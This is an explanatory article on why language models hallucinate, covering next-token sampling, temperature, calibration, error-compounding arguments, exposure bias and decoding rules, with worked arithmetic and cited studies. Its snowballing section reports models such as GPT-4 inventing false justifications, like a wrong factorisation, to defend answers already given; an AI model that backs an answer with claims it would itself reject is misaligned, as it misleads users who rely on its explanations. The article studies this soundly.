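# Hallucination in language models: why sampling produces confident errors, and whether training can remove them

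## What is a hallucination, and how does a language model choose its words?

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as if it were true. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Much of what they write is accurate, but they sometimes give a wrong date or the title of a book that does not exist. These errors are worded as fluently as the rest of the text, so a reader cannot spot them from the sentence alone.

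A birthday is a convenient example because it has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report that in May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to give a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

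### From question to answer

Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare surname such as Kalai is probably split into two or three.

At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how well it would follow the text so far. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out the arithmetic. The network condenses the text so far into one long list of numbers, h. Each token i in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, wᵢ, and a single extra number, bᵢ, both of which come from training. The score is

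zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

and it is high when the two lists line up. Scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens j makes the values total one. T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities.

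Suppose the model has written "The birthday is" and is choosing among only four months for the next word. The scores below come from Hydari and Iqbal's worked example about a customer-service program, with months in place of its four options.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| June | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| January | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
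| October | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At T = 1 the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. They sum to 19.125, so July's probability is 12.182 / 19.125 = 0.637. Changing the temperature moves probability towards or away from the most likely month, but the order of the months stays the same.

The program now has to pick one. Under sampling it picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A random-number generator produces a number between 0 and 1, and the months divide that range according to their shares: at T = 1, July covers everything below 0.637, June the stretch from there to 0.839, January the stretch up to 0.981, and October the sliver that remains. A draw of 0.70 gives June. (Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would give July.)

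The model then adds "June" to the text and scores the whole vocabulary again to choose what follows "The birthday is June". It repeats this until the answer ends. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, so if "15" had a probability of 0.05 after "June", the model would write "June 15" about once in a hundred tries.

At no step in this loop does the model look up a birthday in a record. It can abstain (decline to answer) only through the same loop. "I don't know" is another string of tokens with its own probability, and the model may sample it instead of a date.

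### Where the probabilities come from

The scores depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Pretraining comes first, on an enormous body of text. Barolo describes one published collection, Dolma, that holds three trillion tokens, about 85% of them from Common Crawl, an archive of the web. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. The quantity that this process drives down is the cross-entropy:

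L = E[−log p̂(x)]

Here x is a real text, p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives it, and E is the average over real texts. The loss is low when the model gives the real text a high probability. In the example above, the loss at that position would have been 0.45 if the real text had read "July", and about 4 if it had read "October". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in the training text aren't labelled true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. This training produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as "a predictor, not an assistant". Given a quiz question, it may continue with another question instead of an answer, because quiz questions on the web tend to appear in lists.

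Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. Developers usually start by pairing instructions with good responses and training the model to imitate those responses. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) notes that this stage still minimises cross-entropy. The training text now consists of helpful replies instead of general web text. If the replies to obscure questions are always specific, the model becomes more likely to give specific answers. Including some "I don't know" replies makes that response more likely too.

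Developers then train the model with rewards. The model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the scores. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the result directly. But a reward scores a single answer, regardless of how the model spreads probability across the possible answers. *Express Your Doubts* observes that the surest way to maximise the reward would be to put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. In practice, developers therefore add a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained model. Training with rewards has a different target from cross-entropy, and it does not guarantee that an answer with a probability of 60% will be right 60% of the time.

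### What counts as a hallucination

Definitions of hallucination vary, but most current ones are close to the one in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which describes hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods". This excludes gibberish, which is not plausible, and short stories, which are not presented as true. A falsehood counts whatever its cause, whether it is a myth the model learned from the web or a wrong date that has no source.

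Researchers call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says a company's revenue exceeded analysts' forecasts, when the news article being summarised says it fell short. A reader can catch this intrinsic error by checking the article. A model makes an extrinsic error if it names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. Kalai's three birthdays are also extrinsic errors. The terms have not always been used this way, however. In older work on summarisation, an extrinsic hallucination was anything that a reader could not verify from the source document, even if it was true.

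Kalai and colleagues (2025) also classify miscounting letters as an intrinsic error. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The answer is in the prompt, but the model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

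In either case, someone has to decide what counts as true. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but is correct about the real world. They conclude that nobody should call an output a hallucination without first specifying the reference for truth, and it is hard to see how hallucination could be measured otherwise. They also want to reserve the word for errors in the model's picture of the world, and to exclude cases where a model may register its own uncertainty but training has pushed it to answer firmly anyway. This distinction is harder to apply, because a wrong birthday looks the same in the output whichever of the two produced it.

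The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, took a very different view in December 2023. In a post that Willison (2023) reproduced, Karpathy wrote that "hallucination is all LLMs do" (LLMs are large language models) and called the models "dream machines". On this view, a prompt starts the dream, and people call it a hallucination only when it turns out to be false. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reports that Karpathy placed search engines at the opposite extreme, with no dreaming and no creativity, and accepted that assistants built on language models need to produce fewer falsehoods. The suggested remedies included giving the model retrieved documents and checking several of its answers for inconsistencies.

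This seems right as a description of the loop, since a draw that yields June 15 is the same sort of event as a draw that yields the true date. But the definition can't be used to measure how often models hallucinate. If all output is hallucination, the rate is 100% for every model, and no training could lower it. The definition also obscures the need to explain why pretrained models, using the same procedure, rarely misspell a word but often get an obscure birthday wrong.

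### Confidence, wording and scores

A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives to that answer being right, which is separate from how sure the sentence sounds. "The birthday is June 15" reads the same whether the model gave the date a probability of 95% or 1%. In the DeepSeek test, the answer format was only a day and month, so the answer could not express doubt.

The probability of a single string can understate a model's confidence in an answer, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. "June 15", "15 June" and "the fifteenth of June" split the probability of one answer among them. Asking the model the same question repeatedly is one way around this. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures a model's confidence in a claim as the share of its fresh answers that do not contradict the claim, then compares that share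 with how decisively the claim is worded.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes faithful calibration, which is agreement between a model's confidence and its wording, from calibration proper, which is agreement between its probabilities and how often its answers are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated in the second sense if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Pretraining tends to produce calibration proper because it minimizes cross-entropy. But a model can have one kind without the other. If it gives each of its answers a 90% probability, writes "almost certainly" every time, and is right half the time, its wording matches its confidence, but its confidence is far too high.

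In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) studied how much information about a model's confidence is lost between its probabilities and its words. They asked models multiple-choice questions in seven languages and measured confidence in four ways. The probabilities on the answer letters were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across repeated answers, hedging phrases, and finally percentages that the models wrote out. Post-training on instructions made the internal probabilities less well calibrated but improved the calibration of the phrases and written percentages. Readers' interpretations add some imprecision too. When native English speakers gave a range of probabilities for each hedged answer, the range was on average about 23 percentage points wide.

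Because a model can decline to answer, scoring it takes more than one number. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and answers 60 correctly, answers 25 wrongly and declines 15. Its accuracy, the share of all questions it gets right, is 60%. Its error rate, the share of all responses that contain a falsehood, is 25%. Its answer rate is 85%, and 60 of those 85 answers, or 71%, are right. If it also guessed on the 15 it declined and got three right, its accuracy would rise to 63% and its error rate to 37%.

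OpenAI published real figures with this pattern for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions.

| | Accuracy | Error rate | Answer rate | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, declining 15 | 60% | 25% | 85% | 71% |
| Example, guessing at all | 63% | 37% | 100% | 63% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 48% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 99% | 24% |

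Accuracy alone would favor o4-mini by two points, even though it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The error rate alone can also mislead, since a model that declined every question would have an error rate of zero. For long answers, it is too coarse, because it counts a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is entirely invented.

Two kinds of remedy act on the model's own choice of words. The first leaves the probabilities as they are and changes how the program chooses from them, for instance with a lower temperature, greedy decoding or a rule that discards unlikely tokens. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that temperature "does not change what the model knows", and the same is true of greedy decoding and discarding unlikely tokens. The second changes the probabilities through further training, so that after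 a question about Kalai's birthday, the true date or "I don't know" becomes more likely than July 3.

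## Why does drawing words by probability produce confident errors?

Most people who write down a birthday know it, and those who don't know it usually write about something else. A language model learns from their sentences without having the knowledge behind them. In its training text, a date almost always follows "The birthday is", and an admission of ignorance hardly ever does, so the model puts nearly all its probability on some date coming next. If the training text held nothing about the person, the model can do no better than spread that probability evenly over the year, at about 0.27% per day.

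When a model doesn't know someone's birthday, it can reasonably spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates. If birthdays fall evenly through the year, this prediction has a cross-entropy of log 365, or about 5.9, and favouring any one date would make the average higher. The error arises in sampling, which has to return a single date. The program prints "June 15", and the sentence doesn't show that 364 other dates were equally likely. The wording still sounds assured because the form of the sentence had a high probability all along.

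In the birthday test that Kalai and colleagues ran at OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, which fits this account. If the model had put 90% of its probability on one date, it would have given three different answers less than 3% of the time, so probably no date was much more likely than the others.

Kalai and colleagues also asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a plausible title for a computer science thesis, but all three were wrong. ChatGPT dated the thesis to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon, DeepSeek to 2005 at Harvard and Llama to 2007 at MIT, but it dates from 2001. A vaguer answer is often more likely to be true. For example, "sometime in autumn" would have been a correct answer about Kalai's birthday. But Kalai and colleagues observe that models, like students sitting an exam, tend to bluff with specific answers.

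Kalai and colleagues trace these errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language rather than to word-by-word generation, and for a single claim they seem to be right. Any probability distribution over whole sentences can also be written as a chain of next-word probabilities, so a program that drew the entire sentence at once from the same distribution would produce "June 15" just as often. They allow that a particular architecture can add errors of its own. Word-by-word generation starts to matter once the answer continues past the date, because the model then predicts the rest from text that includes the date.

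### The model's own words as evidence

In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind analysed this problem with a small game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

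The model predicts the expert's games perfectly. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. When the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with probability 1, which is correct because the chosen box held the prize in every recorded game.

Now the model has to play. It samples a box, say box 1, and adds that choice to the record. Then it applies the same rule as before:

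P(prize | box 1) = 1

The true probability is ½, since the model picked the box at random. It has treated its own guess as if an informed expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their remedy comes from the mathematics of causation, where the notation do(a) marks an action that someone imposes from outside. An imposed choice carries no information about where the prize was, so both boxes keep their probability of ½:

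P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

In the birthday example, the informed expert is the person who wrote the training text. After drawing "June 15", a model continues as if someone who knew Kalai had written that date, so a remark about summer birthdays becomes likely. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food assistant that lists cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos instead, and the assistant agrees, but it lists cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks.

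The problem disappears if the model has the information the expert had. With Kalai's date of birth in the prompt, the model's choice of date is no longer a proxy for hidden knowledge, and treating it as evidence does no harm. Ortega and colleagues show that training with a different error signal for a system's own actions can teach it to treat them as interventions. The game is a toy example, but chat software marks which turns the model wrote, so a model has at least the information it would need to give its own earlier statements less weight.

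### The argument from length

If one draw can go wrong, a long answer with hundreds of draws would seem to have little chance. The best-known version of this argument comes from Yann LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides of a lecture at Harvard. LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

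P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, which is roughly 750 words of English, this gives 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%.

| Error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Training can lower e, but halving it only doubles how long an answer can get before it reaches a given chance of failure. LeCun concludes on his slide that "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)", and recommends systems that plan an answer before producing it. PPC Land reported that he repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025.

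*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same algebra to calculate how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely change the model's score on a test of short questions, lets it complete tasks ten times as long.

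Nobody disputes the algebra of the error-compounding argument, but it rests on assumptions that Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent of one another, and a model never recovers from one. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption. Evidence against independence already existed by then, and at first sight it made the outlook worse.

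### Exposure bias and snowballing

During pretraining, a model predicts each word from the human-written words before it, even if it would have got some of those wrong. When it generates text, it predicts from words it produced itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. They worry that one odd word creates a context unlike anything in the training text, which makes the next prediction worse, and that the text drifts further with every step.

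Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put bounds on the drift. They showed that standard language-model training is a case of behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to act by copying recordings of an expert. Suppose the model's average error per step is ε when it predicts from the expert's text. Over T steps of its own, its total excess error R then satisfies

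Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

The lower bound describes the case where errors don't lead to more errors, and the upper bound the case where each error makes every later step wrong. For 500 steps and ε = 0.001, the bounds are 0.5 and 250.

Arora and colleagues then measured the drift in a small GPT-2 model. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages, let it continue to a length of up to 512 tokens, and compared its probabilities with those of a reference model that had trained further on Wikipedia. They describe the growth as nearly quadratic. Yet the total was only 61% above the lower bound with greedy decoding and 39% above it with plain sampling, while the upper bound at 512 tokens is about 500 times the lower one. Their "error" is also a distance between the two models' probabilities, which can be large even when the text contains no false statement.

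Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, looked at false statements directly. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (it always was)
- whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college (none had)
- whether a traveller could get from one city to another using a list of 12 flights (never)

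These questions take several steps to work out, and a model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces its first token. ChatGPT and GPT-4 still opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 answered 17% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 40%. Whenever they were wrong, they went on to justify the answer. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which actually equals 9685.

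Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about each false justification separately, in a fresh session. GPT-4, for example, answered no when asked whether 13 is a factor of 9677. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. A gap in knowledge can't explain the claims the models rejected. The models had produced them to fit an answer they had already given, an effect Zhang and colleagues named snowballing.

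The low scores make the models look worse than they were, because every question in a set had the same answer and a model that leaned towards the wrong one would fail nearly all of them. This doesn't affect the result on recognition. The main runs used greedy decoding, so chance played no part in the first "No", and error rates were about as high with sampling at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the senator errors disappeared, errors on primes fell to 10% or less, and errors on flights fell to 30% or less. In the answers that were still wrong, a mistake in the reasoning usually led to further false claims.

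Snowballing adds errors only to answers that already contain one, so it doesn't lower the chance of an answer with no errors, which is what LeCun's formula gives. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more answers without errors. At one error per 1,000 tokens, 37% of 1,000-token answers have no errors if errors are independent. If errors come four at a time, there is one cluster per 4,000 tokens, and about 78% of the answers have none.

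### Unequal risk

Many tokens carry almost no risk. After "The birthday is June 15", a full stop is close to certain, while the date was a gamble. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build this into the formula by separating k key tokens, which have an error rate a, from the rest, which have a much lower rate b:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a 1,000-token answer has a 1% error rate at each of 20 key tokens and almost none elsewhere, its chance of being right is about 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If all 1,000 tokens carried the 1% risk, the chance would be about 0.004%.

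However, that comparison makes the two-rate model look better than it is, because it also cuts the total risk by a factor of 50. If errors are independent, only the total risk matters. Twenty tokens at 1% carry the same total risk as 1,000 tokens at 0.02%, and LeCun's formula with e = 0.0002 also gives 82%. Arbuzov and colleagues cite measurements that put key tokens at 5% to 10% of text, or 50 to 100 in every 1,000 tokens. At a 1% error rate, the chance of making no errors is 61% with 50 key tokens and 37% with 100, and the second figure is the same as LeCun's formula gives for a 100-token answer at that rate.

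The model avoids exponential decay only if key tokens become rarer as the text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues think they do, arguing that even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of decisions. If k stops growing, so does the risk. But they say that they have not fitted the model to data, and that no one has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The figure of about 9% comes from a study of which tokens are easier to predict with a long context, and these may not be the tokens where false facts appear. The hypothesis looks doubtful for a biography, because each new paragraph adds names and dates. It is more plausible for a long proof that follows from a few choices.

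### Errors that are not independent

Sinha and colleagues tested independence with a task that needs no outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, answered without written reasoning, it was less than 50% likely to have made no errors by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

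To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that were all correct, or wrong at a chosen rate, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. A model that predicts a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes will tend to produce another mistake.

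Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) repeats that conclusion in its review of the field, but also cites work on conversations in which models that take a wrong turn do not recover. In its own experiments, models that only had to add one to a written counter at each step kept going where models keeping a running total had failed, so the difficulty of each step matters too.

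Self-conditioning is about what happens after an error, but two other studies measured the quantity in LeCun's formula, the share of answers with no error at all. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on shifting each letter of a string along the alphabet, adding long numbers and multiplying strings of quantum operators. The formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, did not fit any of the 19 resulting curves of accuracy against length. Accuracy stayed near perfect for short problems and then collapsed faster than the formula allows, at lengths between 7 and 344 symbols depending on the model and task.

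Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Something about the length itself must raise that rate even when all the earlier letters are correct. A single wrong letter already counts as failure, so any further errors it causes in the same problem can't affect the result.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. At each step a model has to pick out the few relevant tokens and ignore the others, and it does so slightly inaccurately. The inaccuracies add up over the length of the context, and the output changes only when their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a count q of the directions in which an error can go. For q = 2 it reduces to

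accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with independent errors, using r = 0.0001 and an independent error rate of 0.46% per step, so that the two agree at length 100.

| Length | Independent errors | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.25% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks and three models, using 200,000 prompts. It fit well in most cases and failed completely in one. Their results agree with those of Hou and colleagues that accuracy holds up longer than LeCun's formula predicts and then drops more steeply. The two accounts differ on very long tasks, where accuracy declines more slowly under the threshold model. Hou and colleagues compared four curves that include a steep drop, but could not clearly distinguish between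 them with their data. All of these tasks require every symbol to be exact, which is rarely true of prose.

### Whether a wrong turn can be undone

The assumption that a model never recovers from an error has drawn the most argument. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, started a discussion of it. The commenter Razied had defended LeCun with an example in which a model annotating a chess game writes that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the text is now unlike the model's training data. The model continues as if the queen were gone and soon produces nonsense.

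The writer Gwern replied that LeCun was "trivially wrong", citing written-out reasoning as proof. A model can write a wrong answer partway through its working, then revise it and finish with the right one. Its chance of being wrong rises and then falls, which would be impossible if errors could only accumulate.

Razied accepted this for factual errors but held on to a different claim, based on behaviour cloning. Let p be the distribution of human text and q the model's. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability of about exp(−nH(p)), where H(p) is the entropy, or average unpredictability, of each token. Text that the model writes will typically be less probable under p, and the ratio of the two shrinks as

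exp(−nτ), with τ = D(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)

where D measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one. So the longer the model writes, the less its text resembles anything that people write. It has few examples of how to continue from there, and Razied thought it would take an impractically large collection of model mistakes with human corrections to supply them.

The post's author answered that almost any two different distributions drift apart in this way over long sequences. That seems right. One novelist's next chapter would be extremely improbable under another novelist's habits, but it can still make sense. The relevant test is whether each step is good given the text so far. The derivation also needs τ to be positive, which isn't guaranteed at low temperatures, where a model's text can be more predictable than human text. Razied later tried the chess example on GPT-4. It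 played about 30 moves before losing track of the board, and Razied became less convinced that such models were doomed.

Results since then favour Gwern where a model can check its working. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. R1 writes far more tokens than V3 to reach its answer, and by LeCun's formula that should have made it less reliable. For GPT-5, 80% success over 2,176 steps works out at about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps. (These are 2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced.)

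Miranda proposes replacing LeCun's formula with a process with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track. If a model goes off track with probability 0.001 per step and returns with probability 0.05, it spends about 98% of its steps on track over a long run, however long. Miranda suggests testing this on systems in which a program checks each step, but reports no results yet.

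Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues for the other side with a proof. If every step has at least a probability ε of going unacceptably wrong, the chance of failure over L tokens is at least

1 − γ(L) e^(−εL)

where γ(L) is at most 1 and shrinks as earlier errors add to later ones. How fast it shrinks depends on how the parts of a text rely on one another. In code, most dependencies are local and an error tends to stay where it is. In a poem, any line may depend on any other, and an early error spoils the whole. But the proof assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which is exactly what Gwern disputed. It is a more detailed version of LeCun's argument with the same weak point. Majumdar also shows that an outside checker that corrects the text along the way slows the decline.

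A model can abandon a false start in a calculation without harm, because only the final answer counts. The reader of a biography receives the whole text, so a wrong date on the first page remains an error even if everything after it is true. To recover, the model would have to go back and correct the date, and it would need some sign that the date was wrong.

### Long factual answers

For long prose, the number of errors is more informative than the chance of having none. *Lost in Stories* (2026) counted contradictions in stories written by current models and found that they grow roughly in proportion to length, as they would if the error rate were constant. It found no sign of the accelerating growth that exposure bias might cause. The correlation between contradictions and length was 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

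Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the individual claims in long answers to see whether one false claim makes another more likely to follow. Hard topics would produce that pattern by themselves, so Chakrabarti used only answers that mixed true and false claims. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The chance of a false claim after a true one was 74% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one.

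Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is true only relative to each model's own starting error rate. On one set of questions, 63% of the smallest model's claims were false at the start of its answers, and the rate rose by about a seventh, to roughly 72%, by the end. The rate for a model with 32 billion parameters more than doubled, from 11% to about 28%, but that model was still far more accurate at the end of its answers than the smallest was at the start.

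Chakrabarti also tracked the model's probabilities as a false claim began. The model's uncertainty about the next token jumps, as it should for a guess, then falls by half within a single token. Its disagreement with a stronger model takes three to five tokens to fall by as much. When Chakrabarti used the stronger model to steer the weaker one away from the tokens on which they disagreed most erratically, the rate of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. The weaker model could not have done this alone, because its own uncertainty had already fallen after the guess.

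## Can a different way of choosing words remove the errors?

The rule that picks each token is separate from the model, so a developer can change it without any training. Sampling and greedy decoding are the simplest rules, and temperature gives a range of settings between them. At a temperature of 0.5, for instance, the program in effect squares every probability and rescales the results so they add up to one.

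Other rules discard the unlikely end of the list, rescale what remains and draw from that:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, however close or far apart their probabilities are.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The group is small when one token dominates and large when many are about equally likely.
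- Min-p sampling keeps every token that has at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1 and a top token at 0.5, the cut-off is 0.05.

These cut-offs prevent one kind of error, garbled words. At any point in a text, tens of thousands of tokens would make no sense, and each has a tiny probability. If their combined probability is 1% at every step, plain sampling will pick at least one of them in 63% of 100-token answers. The cut-offs do much less to prevent a wrong birthday, because a plausible date is near the top of the list, where all of these rules keep it.

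The rules so far choose one token at a time, and the most probable token doesn't always lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives June a probability of 0.6 as someone's birth month and October 0.4. It spreads June's share evenly over 30 days but puts 90% of October's share on the 9th. Greedy decoding picks June and then a day, which gives a date with a probability of only 0.02, while October 9 has a probability of 0.36. Beam search addresses this by keeping several partial answers at each step and dropping the least probable. With two partial answers, it keeps both months until it has scored the days, and it finds October 9.

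### The limit on any rule

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four candidate answers to a question, A to D. The model is calibrated, so over many such questions A is right 40% of the time, B 30%, and so on. The table treats each answer as a single token and shows how often the program would choose it under each rule.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Wrong | Two runs differ |
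|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.325 | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.163 | 72% | 74% |
| Plain sampling | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 70% | 70% |
| Top-p of 0.9, or min-p of 0.3 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0 | 68% | 64% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0.133 | 0.033 | 67% | 61% |
| Top-k of 2 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0 | 0 | 64% | 49% |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0% |

If a rule outputs answer i with probability qᵢ, and that answer is right with probability pᵢ, then

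P(correct) = Σᵢ qᵢ pᵢ

This is a weighted average of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an average can't be higher than its largest term. Any rule that must output one of the four is therefore wrong at least 60% of the time. Only declining to answer can bring the error rate lower. A model that declined whenever its best answer had a probability below 0.5 would make no errors on questions like this, but it would also lose the 40% it would have got right by giving its best answer.

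Greedy decoding gains only ten points over plain sampling because it loses the correct answers that sampling sometimes draws when the top answer is wrong. Out of 100 such questions, the top answer is right on 40, and a random draw gets 24 of those wrong. On the other 60, a random draw gets 14 right. Greedy decoding avoids the 24 errors but loses the 14 correct answers, so the number of wrong answers falls from 70 to 60. It also gives the same 60 wrong answers every time. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays, greedy decoding gains nothing, because the date it picks is wrong 364 times in 365, the same as a random draw.

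The limit assumes that the model is calibrated and that the rule uses only the model's final probabilities. A rule could do better by correcting miscalibrated probabilities or by using information from another source.

### Temperature and factual accuracy

Recent experiments mostly find that temperature has little effect on factual accuracy. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked models 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. They ran four open reasoning models at temperatures 0 and 1 and kept every other setting the same. An answer failed if it gave none of the published values or added a wrong one, so "I don't know" counted as a failure. Failure rates were between 23% and 30%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the failure rate by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage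 points in three models and raised it by 0.9 points in the fourth, Gemma-4-31B.

That is well short of the ten points in the four-candidate example. One explanation is that most of the failures are answers the models give on nearly every draw. Another is that temperature 0 selects the most probable next token at each step of a model's reasoning, and the conclusion of that single path may not be the one the model would reach most often when sampled.

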